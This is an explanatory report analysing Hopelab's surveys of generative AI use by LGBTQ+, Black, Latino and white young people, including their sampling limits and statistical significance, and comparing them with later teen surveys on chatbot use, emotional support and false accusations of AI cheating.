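# Hopelab's survey findings on generative AI use by LGBTQ+, Black and Latino young people

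## What did Hopelab ask, whom did it ask, and how reliable are the group comparisons?

Hopelab is a US organization that works on the mental health of adolescents and young adults. In June 2024, it and two partners published a national survey of how people aged 14 to 22 use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or sound in response to a request. About half of people in this age group had tried it by late 2023. The survey compared Black, Latino and white young people, and LGBTQ+ young people with their cisgender and straight peers.

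Those comparisons follow from Hopelab's mission. Hopelab began more than twenty years ago as a research lab exploring a video game for teens with cancer, according to the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation's *The Relationship Between Young People and Technology*. Today it describes its purpose as improving the mental health of "Black, Brown, and Queer young people"; in older texts it refers to Black, Indigenous and other people of color and to LGBTQ+ youth. Hopelab is also an impact investor, meaning it invests in ventures for their social effect as well as their return. It backs founders who build mental health products for these same groups, so it has a stake in the field it studies. Hopelab paid for the survey, but an outside institute collected the data.

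Hopelab's partners were Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and the Center for Digital Thriving, a research center at Harvard's Graduate School of Education. Common Sense Media's *New Report Uncovers Young People's Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024) announced the joint report, *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI*, on June 3, 2024. The report draws on two separate surveys, and nearly all its percentages come from the first.

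### Who answered

NORC at the University of Chicago, a research institute, ran the main survey online from October 4 to November 14, 2023, with 1,274 respondents. The AI questions were one block in a longer questionnaire on social media and mental health. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Madden, Calvin and Hasse, 2024), the report on that larger study, contains the full methodology.

Three quarters of the respondents, 517 teens (14 to 17) and 441 young adults (18 to 22), belonged to AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel, for which NORC selects the members instead of accepting volunteers. NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025) describes how staff draw households at random, each with a known chance of selection, and then recruit them by mail, by telephone and in person. Knowing that chance allows statisticians to generalize from the sample to the country. Many people still decline,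 and the response rate, counting dropouts at every stage, was 4.3% for young adults and 2.6% for teens.

The other 316 respondents, all aged 18 to 22, came from an opt-in panel run by Dynata. People choose to join an opt-in panel, usually for small rewards, and the chance that any given person would end up in it is unknown. NORC used Dynata to oversample small groups, which means recruiting extra members so that each group is large enough to analyze. The final sample included 346 Black, 375 Latino and 251 LGBTQ+ respondents. For results about all young people, NORC weighted these groups down to their true share of the population.

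Pollsters have good reason to distrust opt-in respondents, especially in these groups. For the Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 opt-in adults four trap questions, including whether they had ever visited the International Space Station. To that question, 10% said yes, and 18% failed at least one of the four. The failure rate was 22 percentage points higher among respondents who called themselves Hispanic than among white respondents, and it was also especially high among those who gave an age of 18 to 29. Insincere respondents tend to claim those identities, often falsely, and to say yes to whatever they are asked, so Mercer does not conclude that young or Hispanic people answer carelessly.

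NORC removed 44 responses from Hopelab's survey because the respondent had skipped half the questions, rushed through the survey, or given the same answer throughout every grid. According to Mercer, speed and same-answer checks miss most bogus respondents. Some probably remain among the 316, and any who tick every box in a list of AI uses would inflate the figures for the oversampled groups. The teens all came from the probability panel, so a table of uses by race for teens alone would have been a good check, but the 2024 report doesn't include one.

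NORC uses a weighting method called TrueNorth to adjust the opt-in sample based on the probability sample. NORC (2023), which sells the method, found in four case studies that it cut the bias of opt-in samples by a factor of four or more. But weighting cannot identify individual respondents who lied about their age.

Only two people took the survey in Spanish, so the Latino results describe young people comfortable answering in English. Madden and colleagues had no usable measure of household income, so differences in income could partly explain a gap between Black and white respondents. The totals include Asian and Native American respondents, but there were too few of them for separate results. The LGBTQ+ category includes anyone who described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual, pansexual, asexual, transgender or nonbinary. The LGBTQ+ comparisons leave out people who skipped those questions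 or answered "I don't know".

The second survey contributed one question, which teens answered in their own words: "What's one thing adults should know about how teens use artificial intelligence (AI)?" The polling firm SSRS reached 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17 through their parents in October and November 2023, using its own panel plus opt-in panels that oversampled Black and LGBTQ+ teens. The survey was about pressure and burnout, and its main results appear in SSRS's *Unpacking Grind Culture in American Teens*. According to the *2024 CDT Impact Report* (2025), the Center for Digital Thriving saw a chance to add to the study because generative AI was in the news. The question asks about teens in general, so an answer about cheating or loneliness may not describe the teen who wrote it. The researchers sorted the answers into themes but reported no counts.

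Young people also helped with the research. For the main survey, the team spoke with 39 people aged 14 to 22 in interviews and focus groups, and another 25 commented in writing on drafts. They influenced the choice of topics and the wording, and a separate group helped interpret the results. For the second survey, 19 teens who had not taken it discussed the findings in focus groups, according to Common Sense Media's *New Survey Shows Young People Are Under Pressure*. Young people's involvement probably made the questions clearer, but it doesn't affect whether the sample represents the country.

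### What NORC asked, and the overall results

Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and an AI photo editor as examples. Six questions followed, but not everyone saw all of them.

| Question | Who answered | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you use it? | Everyone | Six frequencies from never to daily, or not knowing what it is |
| What do you currently use it for? | People who had ever used it (632) | Schoolwork, job, images, music or sounds, code, information, ideas, something else |
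| Why haven't you used it? | People who had never used it but knew of it (510) | Eight reasons, or another |
| How will it affect your life in the next ten years? | Everyone | Mostly positive, mostly negative, both, neither, no opinion |
| What excites you most? | Those who expected positive or mixed effects | Own words |
| What worries you most? | Those who expected negative or mixed effects | Own words |

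The list of uses has no entry for emotional support, advice on personal matters or companionship. Someone who talked to a chatbot because they were lonely could only tick "something else", which 8% of users chose. The 2024 report therefore has no percentage for support or companionship in any group. Its only information on the subject comes from the teens' written answers in the SSRS survey.

Two other details affect how to interpret the numbers. The survey asked everyone who had ever tried generative AI what they "currently" use it for, including the third of them who had used it only once or twice. The question about reasons for not using AI was meant for people who knew what it was, but one in five chose the answer that they hadn't known such tools existed. Some of them may have learned about the tools from the survey's introduction.

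Overall, 51% of respondents had used generative AI at least once, 41% never had, and 8% did not know what it was. Only 4% used it daily or almost daily, and another 11% used it once or twice a week. Among users, 53% used it to get information, 51% to brainstorm and 46% for schoolwork. Over the next ten years, 41% expected generative AI to have both good and bad effects on their own lives, 19% mostly bad and 16% mostly good. These figures are from the autumn of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the levels of use are long out of date.

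### How large a gap has to be

The margin of error describes how much the percentages would likely vary between samples of 1,274 young people drawn the same way. For a simple random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), or 2.7 points for 1,274 people. Madden and colleagues report a margin of 5.9 points, more than twice as wide.

The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling method raise the variance of an estimate. Weighting reduces precision because a few respondents with large weights can swing a result. Here the design effect is (5.9 / 2.75)², or about 4.6, so the 1,274 respondents give as much precision as a simple random sample of about 276. This design effect is much higher than the averages of 1.5 to 1.6 in NORC's case studies of samples blended in this way.

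The whole-sample margin does not settle whether two groups differ, so it helps to work one case through. Among LGBTQ+ respondents 28% expected generative AI to affect their lives mostly for the worse, against 17% of cisgender and straight respondents. The chart gives group sizes of 154 and 984. Under simple random sampling the standard error of the gap is

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 154 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 984) = 0.038

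and the gap of 0.11 divided by 0.038 gives z = 2.9. A gap counts as statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ. A design effect divides z by its own square root. The gap therefore stays significant only while the design effect for this comparison is below (2.9 / 1.96)², or about 2.2. At 4.6 it would fail.

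The methodology lists 251 LGBTQ+ respondents, not 154, so 154 is most likely the number after weighting. It is 13.5% of the two groups combined, and other results from the same survey imply a weighted share of about 14%. Social media helped 74% of LGBTQ+ users and 52% of other users feel less alone, and the figure for all users would be the reported 55% if LGBTQ+ users made up about 14% of them. If 251 LGBTQ+ people answered, the evidence for the gap is stronger. The table shows z for both counts, keeping the total at 1,138.

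| LGBTQ+ respondents | Design effect 1 | 1.6 | 3 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 251 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

With 251 respondents, the gap remains statistically significant for any design effect up to about 3.3. The design effect for this comparison may well be lower than the whole-sample figure of 4.6. Part of that figure comes from differences in weight between groups, as when NORC scales an oversampled group down, and those differences don't affect percentages calculated separately for each group. But this part is small, since scaling LGBTQ+ respondents from 20% of the sample to 14% raises the variance by only about 2%. Most of the increase in variance must come from unequal weights within groups, and how unequal they are among LGBTQ+ respondents is not public. Recruiting extra LGBTQ+ respondents may have made their weights more equal, since fewer of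 them then have to represent a great many others.

The 2024 report marks the 11-point gap as significant, but Madden and colleagues do not say whether the test took the weights into account, so the result does not settle whether the gap is real. Statisticians also have no agreed way to estimate variance when a sample includes opt-in respondents, according to the notes to a later poll by AP-NORC (2025), the polling center that NORC runs with the Associated Press. The gap is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the two printed percentages suggest.

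Madden and colleagues also describe no correction for running many statistical tests. The four multiple-choice questions have 29 answer options between them, so comparing LGBTQ+ with cisgender and straight respondents on each would produce one or two "significant" gaps by chance even if the groups were identical. The 2024 report lists nine such gaps, too many for chance to explain them all, but one or two could be due to chance, most likely among the narrower ones.

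The comparisons by race need the same caution, because the charts on what people use AI for are based on 158 Black, 190 Latino and 225 white users. For percentages near 50%, a gap between Black and white users has to reach about 10 points to be statistically significant under simple random sampling. It has to reach 15 points with a design effect of 2.2, and about 22 points with a design effect of 4.6.

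## How do Black, Latino and white young people differ in using and judging generative AI?

In late 2023, 48% of Black, 51% of Latino and 50% of white respondents had tried generative AI. According to the 2024 report from Hopelab, Common Sense Media and the Center for Digital Thriving, 22% of Black and 18% of Latino young people used it at least weekly, compared with 10% of white young people. But Black and Latino respondents were also more likely not to know what the tools were.

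| How often they used it | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily or almost daily | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Once or twice a week | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| Once or twice a month | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Once or twice a year | 7% | 5% | 9% |
| Only once or twice ever | 10% | 14% | 21% |
| Never | 37% | 39% | 45% |
| Did not know what the tools are | 15% | 10% | 5% |

About 42% of white users had used generative AI only once or twice in their lives, compared with 27% of Latino and 21% of Black users. Some Black and Latino young people didn't know what the tools were, which lowered their groups' overall rates of use. Among respondents who did know, 56% of Black, 57% of Latino and 53% of white young people had tried them.

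### What users did with it

Black users had the highest figure for all seven activities on NORC's list. The last column shows which gaps were statistically significant.

| Use, among those who had ever used it | Black | Latino | White | Significant gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 72% | 54% | 41% | All three groups differ |
| Brainstorming | 68% | 51% | 42% | Black users above both others |
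| Schoolwork | 62% | 48% | 40% | Black users above both others |
| Pictures or images | 51% | 39% | 24% | White users below both others |
| Sounds or music | 42% | 27% | 7% | All three groups differ |
| Help in a job | 33% | 24% | 10% | White users below both others |
| Writing code | 31% | 18% | 8% | White users below both others |

These percentages cover only the young people who had used the tools, about half of each group. If 48% of Black young people had used them and 72% of those users did so to get information, then about 35% of all Black young people used them for that purpose (0.48 × 0.72). The same calculation gives 28% for Latino and 21% for white young people.

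The seven gaps between Black and white users range from 22 to 35 points, and all would remain statistically significant even at the whole-sample design effect of 4.6. Of the gaps between Latino and white users, only the one for sounds and music would remain significant at that design effect.

Some of the difference probably comes from how often people used the tools. NORC asked about current uses, and someone who had opened ChatGPT once would have had little to report. If nobody who had used generative AI only once or twice ticked "get information", then 91% of the remaining Black users and 71% of the remaining white users ticked it, and the gap falls from 31 points to 20. The same assumption doesn't narrow the gap in making music.

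Bogus respondents from the opt-in panel may well have widened the gaps too, but they are unlikely to have created them. People who tick every box inflate the figures for rarer activities most, and the ratios between Black and white users are indeed largest for music, code and job help. But a quarter of Black users would have had to tick every box to produce the gap in coding, and about half to produce the gap in getting information, if the rest had answered as white users did. Both shares exceed the 18% who failed a trap question in Mercer's study, and only some of Hopelab's Black respondents came from an opt-in panel.

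### Why some had not tried it, and what young people expected

Respondents who had never used generative AI could choose several reasons.

| Reason for not using it | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not be helpful to me | 17% | 40% | 36% |
| Did not know the tools existed | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| Do not know how to use them | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Associated with cheating or stealing others' work | 19% | 16% | 27% |
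| Concerned about privacy | 13% | 18% | 26% |
| Have heard they are inaccurate or biased | 5% | 19% | 14% |
| Would not be fun | 7% | 18% | 12% |
| Do not have access | 15% | 13% | 8% |

Black non-users most often said they didn't use the tools because they hadn't known about them, while Latino and white non-users most often doubted that the tools would help them. About 28% of all Black young people, 21% of Latino young people and 12% of white young people were unfamiliar with the tools, counting both the non-users who gave that reason and the respondents who said at the outset that they did not know what the tools were.

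Black non-users raised fewer objections partly because some had never heard of the tools, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who ticked "didn't know" ticked nothing else, only 26% of the other Black non-users thought the tools would be unhelpful, compared with 42% of the other white non-users. Only 5% of Black non-users cited inaccuracy or bias, so the risk that AI systems treat Black people unfairly was rarely a stated reason for not using them in 2023.

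The differences in access are not statistically significant. The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners caution that some young people who said they lacked access may have misunderstood how to get it.

Black young people were the least likely to expect generative AI to affect their lives mostly for the worse over the next ten years (12%, compared with 23% of Latino and 19% of white young people). They were also the most likely to have no opinion (23%, compared with 14% of Latino and 16% of white young people), so their lower pessimism does not mean they were enthusiastic. Among young adults, 20% of Black respondents expected mostly positive effects, compared with 12% of Latino respondents.

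Treating Black and Latino young people as a single group works poorly for much of this survey. Latino respondents resembled Black respondents in weekly use and in the share who did not know of the tools, but they resembled white respondents in their pessimism, their doubt that the tools would help them, and the share of users who turned to AI for brainstorming and schoolwork.

### What later surveys of teens found

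Use has risen a great deal since then. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) found that 70% of teens aged 13 to 17 used AI for schoolwork in spring 2026. A separate Common Sense Media survey (2026) found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used AI.

The best recent evidence on race comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Ipsos recruited them through parents in its probability panel, so the sample doesn't have the selection problem of opt-in surveys. Pew also accounted for weighting in its significance tests. The margins of error are still wide, at 7.8 points for Black teens, 6.1 for Latino teens and 4.9 for white teens.

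By 2025, Black and Latino teens were more likely than white teens to use chatbots. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, reported that 69% of Black, 68% of Latino and 58% of white teens used them. Daily use was 35% among Black teens, 33% among Latino teens and 22% among white teens. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, used the same survey to report what teens had used chatbots for. Their percentages are of all teens, including those who didn't use chatbots.

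| Have ever used a chatbot for | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 61% | 61% | 52% |
| Schoolwork | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Summarizing an article, book or video | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 47% | 42% | 33% |
| News | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| Casual conversation | 22% | 18% | 14% |
| Emotional support or advice | 21% | 13% | 8% |

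Entertainment was the only use for which the groups did not differ significantly. Pew's results make it harder to dismiss Hopelab's as a product of the opt-in panel, though the two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions. Pew's results also suggest that white young people have been catching up with Black young people in relative terms. In 2023, about 24% of all Black and 12% of all white young people used generative AI to make images, a ratio of two to one. In Pew's survey, the ratio is 1.4 to one.

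Latino teens again resembled Black teens in some ways and white teens in others. They were as likely as Black teens to use chatbots for schoolwork, and 16% of them did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 18% of Black teens and 6% of white teens. But 37% of Black teens felt extremely or very confident using chatbots, compared with 26% of Latino teens and 23% of white teens.

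In October 2025, the education nonprofit Britebound surveyed students in grades 7 to 12 and got results that conflict with Pew's from the same autumn. White and Asian teens reported the most frequent and varied AI use, while Black and Latino teens used AI less often and for fewer things, according to Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026). Timing can't explain the conflict, but wording might, since Pew asked about chatbots and Britebound asked about AI tools more generally.

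An earlier survey of 1,045 teens aged 13 to 18, which Ipsos conducted for Common Sense Media between March and May 2024, supports Pew's finding on the range of uses. Black and Latino teens reported a wider variety of activities than white teens, according to Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop*. Three surveys point to higher use among Black and Latino teens and Britebound's does not, so higher use is more likely, though not settled.

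### Could income or time online explain the gaps?

Hopelab's survey does not show why the groups differed. It had no usable measure of income, and the published comparisons do not account for respondents' schools or the devices they owned. The 2024 report calls for research on how generative AI affects people of lower socioeconomic status.

Pew's figures allow a rough check on whether income explains the racial differences. Chatbot use was higher in households earning at least $75,000 a year (66%) than in those earning under $30,000 (56%). Black and Latino households have lower incomes on average, so income differences should have lowered their teens' use rather than raised it. But heavy reliance on chatbots for schoolwork was most common among the poorest teens, 20% of whom did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, against 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. Income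 could therefore account for part of the racial gap in reliance. McClain and colleagues do not compare Black, Latino and white teens with similar household incomes, which would be needed to find out how much.

Time online is a more promising explanation for the gap in overall use. Faverio and Sidoti found that 55% of Black and 52% of Latino teens were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of white teens. The racial gap in daily chatbot use is smaller. Teens who spend more of the day online have more chances to try a chatbot, so the gap in chatbot use may have little to do with AI itself. Nobody has tested this, and Faverio declined to guess at the reasons, according to the technology news site Dataconomy.

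### Emotional support

Black teens stand out most in Pew's survey for using chatbots for emotional support or advice, a use missing from NORC's list. Pew found that 21% of Black teens had done this, compared with 13% of Latino and 8% of white teens. Black teens' higher overall chatbot use explains only a little of the difference. Among teens who use chatbots at all, the shares work out to about 30% of Black, 19% of Latino and 14% of white teens.

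Two other studies found a similar gap. Surgo Health, a company that analyzes health data, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24. In that survey, 18% of Black and 6% of white young people used AI at least weekly to talk through something emotional or for mental health support, according to *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026). A 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found that nearly one in five young people sought mental health advice from chatbots, and that Black youth were more likely to do so monthly, according to the medical news outlet AJMC.

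How often people use AI for support says little about whether it is good for them. Surgo Health worked with two nonprofits, Young Futures and the Jed Foundation, and sorted young people into six profiles according to their use of AI, their attitudes and their circumstances. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) describes them:

| Profile | Share of young people |
|---|---|
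| Well supported, light use | 32% |
| Distressed and distrustful, low use | 10% |
| Optimistic, heavy use for learning and creating | 10% |
| Confident and curious, use for exploring and learning | 10% |
| Emotionally vulnerable, heavy use for connection and coping | 9% |
| Under pressure, see AI as a threat to their future | 7% |

Another 21% had never used AI, and 1% did not know what it was.

Black users were more likely than others to be optimistic heavy users, and Latino users were more likely to be emotionally vulnerable heavy users. Pew, however, found that Black teens seek emotional support from chatbots more often than Latino teens do. The two findings are compatible if many Black users who ask a chatbot for advice also have people to turn to and use AI for many other purposes. Income may play a part too, since young people whose families receive government assistance were also more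 likely to be optimistic heavy users.

LGBTQ+ young people were more often in the distressed and distrustful group. Vilcarino reported that this group and those who had never used AI together made up 47% of LGBTQ+ respondents, compared with 31% of all young people.

According to the Jed Foundation, young people who used AI to cope with mental health problems had more trouble than others getting professional care, for instance because it cost too much or they did not know help existed. These barriers would help explain the racial differences in seeking support only if Black youth face them more often than others. Young people discussed this in Hopelab's later interviews.

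### Schoolwork wrongly flagged as AI-made

Black teens used AI more for schoolwork and were also more likely to report being falsely accused of using it. In the spring 2024 survey that Ipsos ran for Common Sense Media, 20% of Black teens said teachers had flagged their work as AI-made when it was not, compared with 10% of Latino teens and 7% of white teens, according to Common Sense Media's *Conversations Help Young People Navigate AI's Complexities* (2024). Klein (2024) reported in *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* that the figure for all teens was about 10%.

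Common Sense Media suggested that detection software, and the way teachers use it, may be worsening existing racial disparities in school discipline. That is plausible, but the survey could not separate the software's errors from teachers' own suspicions. It also relied on teens to report truthfully that the work was theirs. Some may have denied using AI, but that would explain the gap only if Black teens were much more likely to do so than others. Teachers may also have checked students more closely if they knew those students used AI for other assignments. This would have exposed Black teens to more false accusations even if teachers and software judged every essay the same way.

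## How do LGBTQ+ young people use and judge generative AI?

The Center for Digital Thriving and its partners found no significant difference in how often LGBTQ+ young people and their cisgender and straight peers used generative AI in late 2023, but LGBTQ+ young people expected less good to come of it. There were nine significant differences between the groups in what users did with the tools, why others avoided them, and how respondents thought AI would affect their lives.

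| Answer | Who answered | LGBTQ+ | Cisgender/straight | Significant up to a design effect of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it to get information | Users | 43% | 54% | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Use it to brainstorm | Users | 41% | 53% | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Use it to make pictures or images | Users | 40% | 29% | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| Have heard it is inaccurate or biased | Non-users | 34% | 14% | 2.7 to 4.1 |
| Would not be fun | Non-users | 36% | 9% | 4.9 to 7.7 |
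| Associated with cheating or stealing others' work | Non-users | 36% | 22% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Did not know the tools existed | Non-users | 9% | 22% | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Expect mostly negative effects | Everyone | 28% | 17% | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Expect mostly positive effects | Everyone | 9% | 18% | 3.1 to 4.3 |

The last column shows the results of the significance test described earlier. The lower number assumes 154 LGBTQ+ respondents and the higher one 251. Both assume that LGBTQ+ respondents were as likely as the whole sample to have used the tools (51%) or never used them (41%). A number below 1 means the gap would not be significant even in a simple random sample.

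The evidence is weakest for the three differences in use. None would remain statistically significant at a design effect of 1.6, which is typical of NORC's blended samples. Gender may also explain part of these differences if the LGBTQ+ group contained more women and girls, who were less likely than men and boys to use AI for information (48% against 57%) and for brainstorming (48% against 58%).

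The figures for non-users come from very few people. About 63 LGBTQ+ respondents had never used the tools if 154 took part, or about 103 if 251 did, so the 34% who cited inaccuracy or bias are about 21 to 35 people. The gaps on fun and on inaccuracy are still wide enough to be fairly convincing, but the gap on cheating is not.

The 34% and 14% cover only non-users, but Hopelab's *Key Findings on Social Media, Digital Tools, & Mental Health*, a fact sheet on LGBTQ+ young people, lists them without saying so. As shares of everyone in each group, they come to about 14% of LGBTQ+ and 6% of cisgender and straight young people.

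Awareness of the tools explains little of the gap between LGBTQ+ non-users and cisgender and straight non-users in citing inaccuracy or bias. Fewer LGBTQ+ non-users said they hadn't known the tools existed, so more were in a position to object to them. But even if everyone who gave that answer chose no other reason and is excluded, 37% of the remaining LGBTQ+ non-users cited inaccuracy or bias, compared with 18% of the remaining cisgender and straight non-users.

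NORC's answer options make it hard to tell what the objections were. Someone who ticked "inaccurate or biased" may have been thinking of made-up facts or of prejudice against LGBTQ+ people. "Cheating or stealing the work of others" covers both students who hand in AI-written essays and companies that train AI on artists' work. Some LGBTQ+ respondents clearly had artists in mind in their written answers. A transgender man who makes art worried that companies would switch to lower-quality AI images to save money, and a nonbinary young adult objected to companies profiting from work that people such as their friends had posted online for free. The researchers chose these answers as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the concern was.

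Expectations for the next ten years differed more clearly. The same share of both groups (41%) expected a mix of good and bad effects, and similar shares had no opinion (15% and 17%). But LGBTQ+ respondents expected mostly bad effects three times as often as mostly good ones, while cisgender and straight respondents were evenly divided between the two. Differences in gender makeup can't explain much of this. Women and girls were more pessimistic than men and boys (21% against 14%), so gender could account for at most 7 points of the gap in pessimism.

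### Ongoing conversations with chatbots

Hopelab's separate survey of LGBTQ+ young people, conducted in November and December 2023, asked about companionship, which NORC's survey did not cover. Parent, Bond and colleagues report the results in Hopelab's *Parasocial Relationships, AI Chatbots, and Joyful Online Interactions* (2024). The survey was mainly about parasocial relationships, the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with celebrities, online creators or fictional characters. The researchers included chatbots because they, too, might meet social needs that go unmet in person.

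The team recruited people aged 13 to 22 through ads on TikTok and Instagram, and excluded anyone who was not LGBTQ+ or never used social media. Of the 1,961 people who responded, 1,715 passed attention and honesty checks, and the analysis covers the 1,526 who also named a favorite LGBTQ+ creator. Nearly three quarters were under 18, about two thirds were transgender or nonbinary, and 93% used social media at least several times a day.

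The main question was whether LGBTQ+ young people had chatted with an AI chatbot over several days or longer, "as if you were chatting with a human friend". Of those surveyed, 40% had, 16% had not but might in the future, and 44% had not and would not. Another question was whether any of their friends had done so.

| Group | Have done it | Might | Would not | Have a friend who has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
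| Teens | 45% | 16% | 39% | 56% |
| Young adults | 26% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| Transgender or nonbinary | 43% | 17% | 41% | 53% |
| Cisgender LGBTQ+ | 35% | 15% | 50% | 42% |
| Boys and men | 44% | 17% | 39% | 50% |
| Girls and women | 37% | 13% | 50% | 43% |
| Nonbinary | 40% | 18% | 43% | 53% |
| Black | 43% | 12% | 44% | 43% |
| Latino | 42% | 17% | 41% | 54% |
| White | 37% | 18% | 46% | 46% |
| Rural area or small city | 42% | 17% | 41% | 51% |
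| Suburb or large city | 37% | 15% | 48% | 47% |

Age made the biggest difference, and the overall figure of 40% is partly due to how young the sample was. If half the sample had been teens and half young adults, the figure would have been about 36%.

Age is unlikely to explain all of the 8-point gap between transgender or nonbinary and cisgender respondents, though it could explain some of it because Parent and colleagues compared groups on one characteristic at a time. Teens were 19 points more likely than young adults to have had such conversations. For age alone to produce the gap, the share of teens would have to be about 42 points higher among transgender and nonbinary respondents than among cisgender ones.

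The differences by race in respondents' own use are not statistically significant. With only about 180 Black respondents, a gap between Black and white respondents would have to be about 8 points to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one. Latino respondents were significantly more likely than Black or white respondents to have a friend who had talked with a chatbot this way, but Latino young people may not do it more, since people with more friends, or more open ones, are also more likely to know someone who does. Hopelab reports that 45% of respondents overall had such a friend, but the results by age and by gender identity both imply about 49%.

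### What the conversations might be for

Parent and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ young people who plan to come out could rehearse the conversation with a chatbot playing a parent or friend, and try different wordings without risking rejection. Those who can't safely come out could use a chatbot to explore their identity in private, and those who know no other LGBTQ+ people could talk to a chatbot imitating one. But the researchers warn that chatbots could make it easier to withdraw from other people.

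The survey did not test these ideas, because it did not ask what the conversations were about. They could have ranged from confiding in ChatGPT to role-playing with a fictional character. One transgender teen, answering a question about joy on social media, listed c.ai (the role-play service Character.AI) along with TikTok and Spotify as distractions from a difficult home life.

After analyzing the data, the team asked nine LGBTQ+ young people to help interpret it. They pointed out that a chatbot always replies, while friends may not. They thought transgender and nonbinary young people used chatbots more because a chatbot may be more accepting than their families and could stand in for a supportive relative or friend. They also suspected that heavy users tended to live in rural or less accepting places, and those who had grown up around other LGBTQ+ people said they felt less need for chatbots.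 But some saw chatbot use as a sign of declining social skills and a way to avoid difficult conversations. The group thought many young people were reluctant to use AI because of its environmental impact and its threat to jobs.

The survey only slightly supports the idea about rural life. Respondents in rural areas and small cities were less likely to rule out such conversations (41% against 48%), but the difference in actual use (42% against 37%) was not significant. The questionnaire also measured loneliness and depression, which would have allowed a better test of whether isolated young people talk to chatbots more. Parent and colleagues compared those measures with respondents' attachment to online creators, but not with their chatbot use.

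### Can LGBTQ+ young people be both skeptics and heavy users?

The group that is pessimistic about AI and the group in which 40% have chatted with a chatbot as if with a friend are to some extent different people. NORC surveyed a national sample, while Hopelab's ads reached frequent social media users who followed LGBTQ+ creators.

Judging by NORC's own results, 40% is probably too high for LGBTQ+ young people in general at the time. Anyone who talks to a chatbot over several days has used it more than once or twice, and only 34% of NORC's respondents had used generative AI that much. LGBTQ+ respondents did not differ significantly in how often they used it. The 40% figure could still be right if many respondents didn't think of role-play chatbots as generative AI.

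The questions also differed. A person can expect AI to do more harm than good over ten years and still talk to a chatbot. Hopelab's chatbot survey also found reluctance, with nearly three quarters of those who had never had such a conversation ruling it out.

The chatbot survey had no respondents who were both cisgender and straight, so it cannot show whether LGBTQ+ young people use chatbots for companionship more than their peers do. The figure for transgender and nonbinary respondents is higher relative to other LGBTQ+ respondents.

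### Did the skepticism last?

In July 2025, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress surveyed 1,304 people aged 13 to 24 for Hopelab. Hopelab's *Mental Health Strains and Future Outlook for LGBTQ+ Young People* (2026) reports that 55% of LGBTQ+ respondents were very or extremely worried that technology or AI would harm their future mental health, by taking jobs or undermining their well-being, compared with 30% of straight and cisgender respondents. The groups included 318 and 863 people respectively, so the 25-point gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

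But LGBTQ+ respondents were more worried about everything on the list.

| Very or extremely worried about | LGBTQ+ | Straight and cisgender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment over sexual orientation or gender identity | 48% | 19% | 29 points |
| Threats to free speech or democracy | 58% | 31% | 27 points |
| Several major crises at once | 58% | 31% | 27 points |
| Limits on reproductive freedom | 53% | 27% | 26 points |
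| Paying for basic essentials | 59% | 34% | 25 points |
| Not being able to afford personal milestones | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Technology or AI | 55% | 30% | 25 points |

The gap on AI in the 2025 poll is no larger than the gap on paying for essentials, so the poll is poor evidence of a concern specific to AI. LGBTQ+ respondents to the poll were also 10 points less likely to be optimistic about their own future, a gap almost the same as those NORC found in 2023 when it asked how AI would affect respondents' lives. Some of the pessimism about AI in the 2023 results may therefore be pessimism about the future in general.

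General pessimism is less likely to explain why some LGBTQ+ young people avoid AI on principle. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with human connection in the age of AI, surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 for a report published in March 2026. Hannah Groos, a youth fellow who worked on the survey, writes in *It's there when people aren't* that it classed 34% of LGBTQ+ youth as "conscious abstainers", compared with 13.5% of others. Groos describes these as people who choose not to use AI at all because of their values.

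That description is a little too strong. According to *Getting Closer*, the Spark & Stitch Institute's summary for parents, abstainers belong to the 28% of respondents who used AI "infrequently or never". One 18-year-old abstainer had only cut back. In the same summary, abstainers make up 55% of this low-use group, or about 15% of all respondents. The 34% and 13.5% can't be shares of the low-use group, because they would have to average 55% and both are lower. They fit as shares of all LGBTQ+ and all other respondents if about 9% of the sample, or roughly 200 people, were LGBTQ+. Even with so few LGBTQ+ respondents, the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

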